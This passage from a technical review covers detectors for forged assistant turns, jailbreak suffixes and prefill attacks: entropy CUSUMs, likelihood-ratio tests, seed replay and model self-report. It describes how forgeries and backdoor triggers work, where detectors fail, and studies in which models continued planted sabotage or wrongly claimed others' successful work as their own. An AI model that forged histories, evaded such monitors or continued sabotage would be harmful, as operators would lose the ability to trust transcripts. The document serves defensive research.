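An appendix provides a check. On a separate collection of 724 attacks and roughly 800 benign prompts, CPD Online caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the benign prompts. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the benign prompts with higher-perplexity ones and reset the threshold, the false-positive rate fell to 20% and then to 18%. A rate of about 22% fits these figures well.

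By the same calculation, windowed perplexity with its best window size, 15 tokens, catches 83% of attacks and flags 42% of benign prompts. At these settings, CPD Online catches about as many attacks with roughly half the false alarms. It still flags more than one in five benign prompts, which is far too many for an application that blocks a conversation because of an alarm.

An operator would choose a different threshold for ordinary traffic than the one that maximises F1 on a balanced benchmark. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried a stricter setting, with a false-positive rate of about 10%, and found that the alarms still fell mostly inside the suffix.

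### Accumulation, surprisal and slack

CPD Online differs from windowed perplexity in that it accumulates evidence and uses entropy instead of surprisal. To test these differences separately, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran both entropy and surprisal from LLaMA-2-7B through a CUSUM and through a simple rule that uses only the highest single-token value.

| Method | Surprisal, F1 | Entropy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
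| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Switching from surprisal to entropy lowered F1 with or without accumulation. The gain therefore comes from accumulation, and the detector would have done better on this model with surprisal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues write that they kept entropy because it allows a baseline from the system prompt and surprisal does not. It isn't obvious why surprisal wouldn't, since the same pass through the model also gives the surprisal of every token in the system prompt.

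Surprisal would also suit forged histories better, since it reacts to a forged word at once and entropy only from the next token on.

CPD Online's F1 also depends on the slack. A slack of −0.5 gave the highest F1 on every model, including 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. With a slack of 0.5, which Page's method would use for a shift of one standard deviation, F1 was lower on every model and fell below that of windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models (0.71 against 0.77 on Vicuna-7B).

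A negative slack is strange in a CUSUM because it adds half a unit at every token even when the entropy is at the baseline, so the score partly measures length. This setting may have worked best because user messages normally have lower entropy than the system prompt, or because the attacks were longer than the benign prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the two groups on perplexity but describe no matching on length. Either way, the best setting depends on how the benchmark was built, and it could easily be wrong for conversations.

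### Attacks that the threshold was not tuned on

In the main experiments, the labelled examples that set the threshold cover all five attack methods. To test performance on an unfamiliar attack, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one method at a time, set the threshold on the others and tested on the omitted one. With a slack of zero and all five methods in the rotation, CUSUM's average F1 across the six models was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for windowed perplexity.

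Much of the fall from about 0.8 comes from the smaller share of attacks in these tests. Each has between 100 and 312 attacks but still about 1,000 benign prompts, so the same number of false alarms lowers precision more. A detector that still caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of benign prompts would average about 0.56. The remaining gap suggests that thresholds transfer imperfectly from one attack to another.

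CPD Online's loss of its lead over windowed perplexity is harder to dismiss. The comparison does favour the baseline, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked its best window for each test after seeing the results. With a slack of −0.5, CPD Online was ahead again by 0.02 to 0.03. AUROC was close to 0.9 for both methods, so both still ranked unfamiliar attacks above most benign prompts. The difficulty is setting the threshold, which would also be hard for a defender against forged histories, who has few labelled forgeries to learn from.

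Because entropy is not a likelihood ratio and tokens are dependent, Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim none of CUSUM's guarantees. They also expect the detector to need recalibration when benign traffic changes. The detector requires token probabilities, which API providers may not reveal.

### Screening prompts for a guard model

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first stage. Some operators run a *guard model*, a second language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used LLaMA Guard, which took about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. In their two-stage setup, CPD Online scores every prompt, and only those that score above a threshold go to LLaMA Guard.

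The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks. At the threshold with the highest F1, the screen avoided 22% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% of calls to the second. When precision or recall could fall as long as F1 stayed the same to two decimals, it avoided 42% and 34%. Windowed perplexity avoided 18% and 14% under the same rule.

These savings come from a very permissive threshold. Even with the 42% saving, the guard received 9,996 prompts. At most 724 of those were attacks, so the screen sent more than half of all benign prompts to the guard. Recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 20 more missed attacks, while precision improved. The benign prompts also had unusually high perplexity by design, which hurts windowed perplexity more than CPD Online.

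A model provider could use the CUSUM score, which takes little compute, to decide which transcripts deserve a slower statistical test or a question to the developer. LLaMA Guard would be the wrong second stage for detecting forged histories because it classifies content as safe or unsafe, and an invented assistant turn that promises a customer a refund is safe in that sense.

### Which forged histories would raise entropy

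Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that optimised suffixes have high entropy because many next tokens are plausible where the model is uncertain, which gives the optimiser more freedom to pick tokens that serve the attack and still read naturally. Someone who invents a refund promise doesn't need that freedom, so this explanation doesn't apply to their text.

Some forgeries should still raise entropy for long enough to trigger an alarm, such as an assistant turn that contains an optimised string, or a long passage of garbled text or of a language the model handles badly. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's uncertainty about the next token tends to rise after a token that is more surprising than the model predicted. A run of such tokens should therefore keep entropy high.

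A fluent forged reply probably would not trigger an alarm, and a baseline taken from the system prompt makes detection harder. G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 on a large Llama model's own chat replies, against 1.74 on web text, while replies by other models averaged only 0.1 to 0.4 above its own. The model didn't write the system prompt, so the prompt's entropy is likely to be well above that of a genuine reply. With the invented baseline from earlier (median 2.0, spread 1.2), a genuine reply with an average entropy of 0.3 has an average Z of −1.4, and a forged one with an average of 0.7 has −1.1. Both keep the total close to zero, so the test misses the forgery.

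The natural remedy would be to calibrate on the model's genuine replies, using a measure of spread other than the median absolute deviation. If half of all entropies lie between 0 and 0.02, the median distance from the median can't exceed 0.02, so σ is at most 0.03. A single token with an entropy of 1, which is not unusual, would then add at least 33 to the total. An operator would also need a supply of replies known to be genuine.

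The direction of the change is uncertain as well. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at models' intermediate layers. They studied harmful requests, not suffixes or forged histories. Compared with benign prompts, entropy tended to fall over the course of a harmful request in a Llama and a Qwen model and to rise in a Gemma model. A CUSUM that accumulates only upward shifts could miss the change in the Llama and Qwen models. The best trend measure reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on those two models, but this fell to 0.35, worse than guessing, when the benign prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. They conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether it is harmful.

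Surprisal also shifts in genuine conversations. Maës, Blache and Becerra-Bonache (2022), in *Shared knowledge in natural conversations*, scored recorded French conversations with GPT-2, a small early language model. Average surprisal was higher when a speaker opened a new topic and then declined for that speaker. Peaks in surprisal coincided with 65% of the topic changes that a linguist had marked, but only 17% of the peaks coincided with a marked topic change. Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, found a similar pattern in English, where the person introducing a topic starts with higher surprisal than the person responding and the two then converge. Both studies call average surprisal "entropy". They show that surprisal shifts around topic changes, but neither used a modern chat model, and they don't measure how often CPD Online would mistake a topic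 change for an attack.

A switch of language may cause more trouble than a switch of topic, because it can last for the rest of the conversation. If the system prompt is in English and the user starts writing in Finnish, the baseline no longer describes the text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues included many languages among their benign prompts and advise operators to audit false alarms by language. They left Finnish and Swahili out of one supplementary test to avoid extreme effects from how the model tokenizes those languages.

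The estimated onset would not help much in telling these cases apart, because people usually change topic or language at the start of a new message, which is also where an inserted turn begins.

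## Likelihood tests for text the model did not write

The entropy CUSUM misses fluent forged replies partly because its baseline comes from the system prompt, which the model didn't write. An assistant turn offers a better reference because the model supposedly wrote every token in it. A detector can test whether those tokens look like draws from the model's own probabilities at each point.

### Entropy on own and foreign text

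G. and Lindsey report that chat models have entropy three to four times lower on their own text than on text they did not write. In their main comparison, five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work. They then put each answer under the assistant label and measured all five models' entropy on it. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This can't be explained by one model writing unusually predictable prose, because the other four models would then also have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

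The difference of 0.1 to 0.4 nats mentioned earlier (the nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) is for models with about 70 billion parameters. The difference is near zero for models with about 2 billion, so the three- to fourfold ratio can't hold for the smallest models.

The effect comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base version of Llama 70B, which has not been post-trained, had nearly the same entropy on the Llama chat model's answers as on the other models' answers. The chat model had lower entropy on its own answers even when they appeared as user messages or without chat formatting, but the gap was widest when they were labeled as assistant messages.

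Each of the five models still had its lowest entropy on its own text when the system prompt told them all to be pirates, or all to be scientists. But a model's entropy rose when it wrote text as one character and then read it as another. A developer who rewrites the system prompt halfway through a conversation could therefore make earlier, genuine replies look slightly more like text the model did not write.

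G. and Lindsey attribute part of the gap to surprising tokens, which are more common in text the model did not write and make it more uncertain about what comes next. They propose that an internal measure of surprise causes this rise in uncertainty. To test this, they averaged Llama 70B's activations over tokens of similar surprisal, then pushed the activations towards one of these averages while the model ran. Pushing towards high surprisal raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprisal reduced it. Pushing towards the averages for high or low entropy had almost no effect.

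These are averages over simple questions, and G. and Lindsey did not build a detector or measure false alarms. A detector based on entropy alone would still need a baseline for normal entropy in each subject and style.

### Surprisal minus entropy

Subtracting entropy from surprisal removes the need for that baseline. Entropy is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model's probabilities. If the model sampled a reply at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged, surprisal minus entropy has an expected value of zero at every token.

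In the earlier example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. "Paris" then scores −0.22 and "Lyon" 1.98, and the average weighted by probability is zero. The average for the next token is zero whatever the model wrote before, so the running sum has no drift even though neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

Changes of topic also disrupt this test less than they disrupt the entropy CUSUM. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that a correctly sampled list of consecutive numbers has lower average surprisal than a list of random ones. Its entropy is also lower, so subtracting entropy from surprisal cancels the difference.

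Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, developed this test for documents such as essays and reports. They attribute a text to a model if the text's average surprisal is within a chosen tolerance of the average entropy. They prove that the chance of wrongly rejecting the model's own text, which is a false alarm when testing for a forged history, falls exponentially with length, whoever the alternative writer is.

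The constants in the proof are large, though. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the main bound requires about 390,000 tokens to guarantee a 1% error rate. In practice, average surprisal converges to average entropy in much shorter texts. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B and found that average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of average entropy. For Llama, a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT both had average surprisal several standard deviations above average entropy. Mudireddy et al. describe 1,000 tokens as relatively short for this purpose, but many assistant turns are shorter.

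Short replies are difficult to test because the scores are skewed. Genuine text occasionally contains a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, and each such token adds about 6.9 to the sum. A threshold of three standard deviations would give very few false alarms if the scores were normally distributed, but it may give many more here. Chebyshev's inequality, the general bound that Mudireddy and colleagues use, allows up to one genuine text in nine to fall outside that threshold.

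Investigators who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them by sampling the next token repeatedly at each position, as Radvand and colleagues do. A thousand samples per position almost matched the exact probabilities in most of their settings, but a 200-token reply then takes 200,000 samples.

### When foreign text passes

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and q those of another writer. For text by that writer, the average of surprisal minus entropy is

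H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) and H(p) are the two entropies, and KL(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also determines CUSUM's detection delay. If the other writer chooses "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%, the sum is 0.67 − 0.33 + 0.31, or about 0.66 per token. At most positions in a chat reply, the next word is much more predictable than in this example. Where the model gives one word nearly all the probability and the forger writes that word, the token provides almost no evidence.

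The average turns negative when the writer is less varied than the model and keeps to words to which the model assigns high probability. A writer who always chooses "Paris" scores −0.22 each time. Mudireddy and colleagues found average surprisal several standard deviations below average entropy in passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama 3.1 8B had evidently memorised. A forged reply made of familiar quotations or stock phrases could produce the same pattern, so a detector has to test for downward drift too.

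A writer other than the model can also score exactly zero. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a forger uses the first two equally often and never the third. The forger's average surprisal equals the model's entropy, so the test can't distinguish the forger's text from the model's, however long the text is. Radvand and colleagues assume there are no such writers when they bound the chance of attributing another writer's text to the model.

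Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. At 0.5, the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. A detector that calculates probabilities at temperature 1 then gets an average of −0.19 for genuine text. It may flag genuine replies for being too predictable, or miss a forgery whose average is near zero. If the temperature is known, the detector can recompute the probabilities and the average returns to zero. A known low temperature even makes detection easier, because genuine text varies less. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so apart from numerical noise, a single other token shows that something is wrong.

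### Comparing two candidate writers

A detector can do better if it uses a second language model, q, to approximate the forger's writing. For each token in an assistant turn, it divides the token's probability under q by its probability under p, then multiplies these ratios together. The product is the likelihood ratio from Page's method, with language models as the two distributions.

Here is the calculation for an invented line in the airline's chat, with q a model that imitates informal human writing.

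| Token | Probability under p | Probability under q | q/p | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| worries | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 6 |
| mate | 0.002 | 0.03 | 15 | 90 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 80 |
| refund | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 64 |
| sorted | 0.01 | 0.16 | 16 | 1,024 |

If the model wrote the text, the expected value of the product stays at 1, as in Lorden's construction, because weighting q/p by p and adding over the vocabulary gives the sum of q, which is 1. The chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states this bound, *Ville's inequality*, in general form. For α = 0.001 the product has to reach 1,000 (a natural logarithm of 6.9), which it does at the sixth token of the invented line.

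This bound limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole conversation, however long it lasts and however often the detector checks it, unlike the bound on CUSUM's average run length. It holds even if the tokens depend on each other, in any way. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses the same inequality, token by token, to detect watermarks (statistical signals that a provider adds to its model's output). The threshold can be stricter than necessary, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to derive a lower one for a monitor that fixes its maximum length in advance.

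Detection speed depends on q. If the forger writes exactly as q predicts, the logarithm of the product grows by KL(q‖p) per token on average. With a divergence of 0.3 nats, it reaches 6.9 after about 23 tokens. If the forger writes in some other style r, the average growth per token is KL(r‖p) − KL(r‖q), so the product tends to grow only if r is closer to q than to p. A poor choice of q can cause missed forgeries but no extra false alarms, provided the operator chose it before reading the transcript. An operator with ten candidate models can average their ten products. The average still obeys Ville's inequality, and its logarithm is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, below that of the best candidate's product.

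The base version of the chat model is one possible q. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) present a text to a chat model as an assistant's answer, then subtract the text's average log-probability under the base model from its average under the chat model. Across five benchmark settings, this separated machine-written from human-written text with an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for entropy alone. They did not test forged turns. A base model would be a weak q against a forger who has another company's chat model write the reply, because that reply may look like assistant text too. That case calls for other chat models as candidates for q.

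No known published experiment applies either test to forged assistant turns. The detector described here combines published methods, and its false-alarm guarantee is proven only for an idealised setting. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of tampered turns, asks the model whether it wrote them. Even a justified alarm shows only that the model probably did not write the text, which may still be legitimate, such as a greeting written by a website's owner.

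### Restarting the total

The product has a serious weakness in long conversations. Genuine text usually fits p better than q, so the logarithm of the product falls. If it falls by 0.2 per token, it reaches about −100 after 500 genuine tokens. A forged turn of 100 tokens that adds 0.3 each then raises it only to −70, so the detector misses the forged turn because the earlier genuine text outweighs it.

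With a CUSUM reset, a forgery late in the conversation counts as much as one at the start, but the test loses its false-alarm guarantee for the whole conversation. At a threshold of 6.9, the average gap between false alarms is only guaranteed to be at least 1,000 tokens, and many genuine conversations are longer than that.

Raising the threshold restores the guarantee. Since a CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every token, the chance of any false alarm over N tokens is at most N times the chance for one test. A threshold of ln(2,000/0.001), or about 14.5, keeps that chance at or below 0.001 over 2,000 tokens.

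Since the transcript marks where each message begins, the detector could instead restart only at the start of each assistant turn. For twenty turns, the threshold is then 9.9. At a gain of 0.3 per token, detection takes about 33 tokens, compared with 48 at a threshold of 14.5. If the number of turns is unknown, the threshold for turn j can be ln(j(j+1)/α), which rises from 7.6 at the first turn to 12.9 at the twentieth and keeps the total risk at α. Restarting by turn works well for inserted replies, but restarting at every token works better for an edit near the end of a long genuine message.

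### Probability ratios in backdoored reasoning

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also runs a CUSUM over log probability ratios, but to detect a different attack. The attacker hides worked examples or instructions in the prompt so that a trigger phrase makes the model add a false step to its reasoning. In one example, the model solves a sum correctly and then multiplies the answer by 2.1. The model writes this reasoning itself, so the transcript is not a forged history.

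STAR divides the probability of each reasoning token given the prompt by its probability without the prompt, using the same model for both. A step that is plausible only because of the planted text has a high ratio. The detector skips the first ten tokens, subtracts a slack of 2.0 from each log ratio and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8.5.

The slack has to be large because the numerator of the ratio is the model with its prompt, which also writes the honest reasoning. The log ratio is therefore positive on average even without an attack, so Ville's inequality gives no guarantee and the threshold has to be set by experiment. For one attack on Qwen3 8B, STAR separated attacked from benign reasoning almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999, but the fixed threshold gave an F1 of only 0.61.

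On the main tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, AUROC was at least 0.98 for every attack and task. Results varied more on larger models. For Qwen3 32B, AUROC fell to 0.75 on a task of joining the last letters of words. On Llama 3.3 70B, at a 5% false-positive rate, STAR caught 82% of one type of attack on one set of arithmetic problems and 53% on another. Some other published figures for the 70B model can't be right. For example, an AUROC of 0.83 appears next to a recall of 99% at a 5% false-positive rate, but that recall implies an AUROC of at least 0.94.

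Accumulating scores across tokens mattered as much here as it did for token entropies. When Park and colleagues replaced the CUSUM with single-token ratios, recall for Llama3 8B on commonsense questions fell from 100% to under 1%. Including the first ten tokens also hurt detection, lowering AUROC on the letter task from nearly 1 to 0.07, which means that benign reasoning usually scored higher than attacks.

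Using STAR unchanged on forged turns would make little sense. In a backdoor attack, the model assigns a high probability to the malicious step given the prompt, but a forged reply tends to have a low probability because the model would probably not have written it in that conversation.

### What breaks the guarantee

Ville's inequality applies only if p is the distribution the model actually sampled each token from. A transcript often lacks the information needed to reconstruct that distribution.

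Unrecorded sampling settings are the simplest problem. Suppose q now gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 in the two-city example. If the model wrote at temperature 0.5 and the detector assumes 1, genuine text raises the log of the product by about 0.07 per token, enough for a false alarm after about 105 tokens. Cut-offs that remove unlikely tokens before sampling have a similar effect. An operator who doesn't know the settings can keep a separate product for each plausible combination and raise an alarm only when all of them have crossed the threshold. The guarantee holds if the true combination is included, but the detector will miss any forgery that fits one of the other combinations well.

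The detector also needs the old weights if the provider has updated its model since the conversation. Even the same weights don't give exactly the same probabilities on different hardware or software. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same input 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced 80 different outputs. For one of their own models, changing the software shifted the results about as much as storing some of its intermediate values at lower precision. These differences are small for a single token but can accumulate over a long conversation.

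Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with because many models reason before they answer, and the transcript may include only the answer. After working through 17 × 23, a model may be almost certain of 391. Without that reasoning, it may spread its probability over several numbers and give the correct answer a low probability. A provider that still has the reasoning, for instance in an encrypted block that the developer returns, can put it back before computing p. Otherwise the test has no valid p for that turn.

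Summaries cause the same problem. If software has replaced the first half of a chat with a paragraph, the later replies still reflect details that the paragraph leaves out. Edits to old messages can also make later genuine replies look improbable, which sometimes helps the detector. Suppose a visitor deletes the "not" from "not refundable" but keeps the next genuine reply, in which the assistant apologises for the refusal. The apology now looks improbable, so the total may rise there, and the alarm would then point to the apology instead of the edited message.

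### Replaying the random choices

A provider that keeps the random seed for each reply can run a much stricter check. The seed determines the random numbers used in sampling, so the same model with the same input, settings and seed should choose almost the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to run this check in a single pass. The verifier runs the model over the finished text, repeats the random draw at each position and counts how many tokens match.

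Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They wanted to detect companies that serve a model incorrectly or in a cheaper form, and did not test forged histories. More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model correctly. Their score also measures how far each mismatched token was from being chosen, since a near tie is probably numerical noise. They could reliably detect large deviations, including text sampled with the wrong seed, after 100 to 500 tokens.

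The wrong-seed result matters for forged histories because a forger can have the same model write a reply in the same context with the same settings. Then q equals p, and no likelihood test can detect the forgery. A seed check still can, because the forged reply was sampled with different random numbers. Without the seed, Karvonen and colleagues use average surprisal, which needed five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults. A company could also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matched.

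The seed check shares most of the other requirements, including the original weights, settings and context. A provider that can store a seed for every reply could store a keyed tag of the reply instead, and check it without rerunning the model.

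## Asking the model whether its words were changed

The likelihood tests need the model's token probabilities, which many API customers can't get. But anyone who can send the model a message can ask it whether it wrote the assistant text in the conversation. Wang and colleagues tried this on tampered assistant text, so their results apply directly to forged histories.

### A test built on harmless preferences

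If an assistant turn describes a crime, the model may disown it because of its content, even if it doesn't recognise that someone else wrote it. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They started with 1,527 questions, asked each in seven wordings, and for each model kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

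They then inserted text arguing for the option that the model normally rejects, in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, they inserted a few sentences that broke off midway, and the model carried on from there.
- At the start of the answer, they inserted an opening of 15 to 30 words, which also broke off midway.
- In the history, they inserted a complete invented reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

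After the model responded, a follow-up message told it that its earlier text might contain insertions. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 34% of the reasoning insertions, 35% of the inserted openings and only 9% of the invented past turns. Visitors could forge past turns in the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied. Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" for untampered text, although the sample is too small to rule out a low rate of such errors.

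Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected far more, including 89% of the reasoning insertions, but it wrongly answered "not me" for 4% of its genuine past turns. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never answered "not me".

These rates depend heavily on how closely the insertions match the model's own style. In the main runs, each model wrote its own insertions on the researchers' instructions, so the wording was already close to its usual voice. When other models reworded the insertions, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected them (the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss) rose nearly fivefold. That would raise its detection rate for past turns from 9% to about 30%, but Wang and colleagues estimated the factor over all three kinds of insertion together. When the model writing the insertions had five genuine replies to imitate, detection by Opus 4.5 fell to 6%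 for reasoning and to zero for openings and past turns.

The wording of the question also matters. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the reasoning insertions. That probably overstates how well it would detect edits to its hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues couldn't access the hidden reasoning, so they put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, after a thinking tag. In 97% of its explanations for these detections, the model cited the unusual structure, mainly the tag.

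For invented past turns, the best prompts either let the model reason first or described the attack in detail. They raised *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of tampered cases detected and the share of genuine cases accepted, to between 69% and 72%, where guessing gives 50%. The detection rate was 38 to 44 percentage points above the false-positive rate, compared with 9 points for the original question. The model's explanations for these detections cited a mismatch of voice 69% of the time and a contradiction 50% of the time. The contradiction was typically between the invented turn and the model's final answer, so a detector that asks before the model replies could not use that cue.

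### Detecting tampering and resisting it

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model went along with the inserted preference or returned to its usual one, which they call *resistance*. This table breaks down Opus 4.5's responses. Two of the columns were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Insertion | Flagged and resisted | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging | Followed without flagging |
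|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Opening of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Whole past turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

In most cases where a model resisted a forged past turn, it did not recognize the tampering. In one case, Opus 4.5 was given a forged turn in which it preferred a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. It switched to the wildflowers but treated the forged turn as its own, explaining that its "first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

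Detection and resistance depend on different things. Inserting an argument for the option the model dislikes, instead of the one it likes, multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Having another model reword the text had a large effect on detection and almost none on resistance. A model can resist without detecting the change because, when asked again, it can give its usual answer without having a view about who wrote the previous one.

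The gap between resisting insertions and detecting them was wider on higher-stakes questions. On 331 questions about ethics and topics such as power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to reasoning insertions rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it blamed the question or called the earlier text its own mistake.

An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm may care more about resistance, since a chatbot that ignores a forged refund promise is safe whether or not it detects the forgery. But a changed answer is weak evidence of tampering, and encouraging resistance can also make a model abandon answers it really gave. A system prompt that warned Opus 4.5 about insertions raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. With the warning, the model also abandoned its earlier answer in 12% of untampered past-turn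 conversations, up from 1%.

### Replaced turns in longer transcripts

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with another model's text. They pointed 14 models to the turn and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to come from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66, and three older OpenAI models scored below 0.5, which means those three tended to give the original turns higher ratings than the replacements.

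The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so the ratings measure whether a turn fits the rest of the conversation. A forger who rewrote every assistant turn in one style would leave few differences to detect. Opus 4.6 was also poor at identifying the inserted sentences, with an F1 of 0.12.

Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. When Wang and colleagues asked them only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned it in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement turn was an apology for knowing nothing about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that turn 100 when asked about tampering, but ignored it when asked only to continue.

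Transcripts of AI agents, which record many steps of tool use, gave less consistent results. Opus 4.5 labeled 88% of 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, as not its own. The false-positive rate is unknown because there were no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that way. Genuine transcripts did exist for harmless tasks. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding work and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on coding work and 74% on chats.

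Some of this apparent recognition came from the test software, which had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The normal transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing the tags cut Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats from 34% to 10%. On coding transcripts the rate rose from 43% to 51%, but with 47 transcripts in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

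Success also misled GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini answered that it remembered "the whole thinking process" when shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector with this bias would miss forged turns in which the work succeeded and wrongly flag the model's own failed attempts. Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

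### Open models and the assistant label

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. They forced each reply to begin with words of compliance, let the model finish it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had done so by accident. Where the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25% of the replies.

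The answers about untampered replies matter just as much for a detector. Across all the requests, the ten models disowned between 14% and 84% of their untampered replies. Llama 3.3 70B disowned 71% of the prefilled replies and 69% of the untampered ones, so its answers are almost useless for detecting tampering. Qwen3 14B did best, disowning 58% of the prefilled replies and 16% of the untampered ones. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the Qwen models nearly always answered no for both prefilled and untampered replies.

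These models seem to recognise mostly harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues edited six of them to remove the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the difference between prefilled and untampered replies fell close to zero in all six. Removing a random direction also narrowed the difference in some models, so refusal may not fully explain the result. Even before this edit, the Qwen models showed almost no difference with harmless prefills of the same length, so they would probably accept an invented refund promise as their own. The Gemma models did distinguish harmless prefills from untampered replies.

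Training helped the models only on the question they were trained on, not on the question about tampering. It also made most of them more likely to comply with forced openings.

The role label can also decide the answer, so a forger who can set the label can exploit it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open models who wrote it. Only seven recognised the assistant version as their own, and they relied on the label, since the words were the same in all three. Qwen3.8-27B claimed the text with a probability of 0.77 under the assistant label and at most 0.07 under the others.

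### Newer models

Researchers can't repeat the first two kinds of insertion on Claude models from 4.6 onwards, because these models don't continue a partly written reply. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't either. On all of these models, researchers can only run the test with invented past turns.

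The available figures for newer Claude models measure resistance to manipulated histories. The UK AI Security Institute gave models transcripts in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Newer models aren't always more resistant, as Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Neither result shows whether the models recognised that someone else had written the earlier turns.

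### Self-report beside a computed statistic

Self-report requires no token probabilities, weights or sampling settings, so a developer with ordinary API access can use it on a closed model. It may also catch contradictions in meaning, which surprisal and entropy don't measure directly. However, it requires an extra query that covers the whole transcript. Letting the model reason first uses more tokens, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 for this reasoning.

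Setting the false-alarm rate is harder than with a CUSUM, because a "me" or "not me" answer has no threshold to adjust. Changing the question can improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's. On the coding transcripts, a prompt that asked for reasoning raised Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy from 54% to 78% but lowered Opus 4.5's from 80% to 52%. A rating from 0 to 100 does allow a threshold, but no result like Ville's inequality links a rating of 90 to a false-alarm rate. The operator would have to calibrate the threshold on labelled examples, and probably again for each new model.

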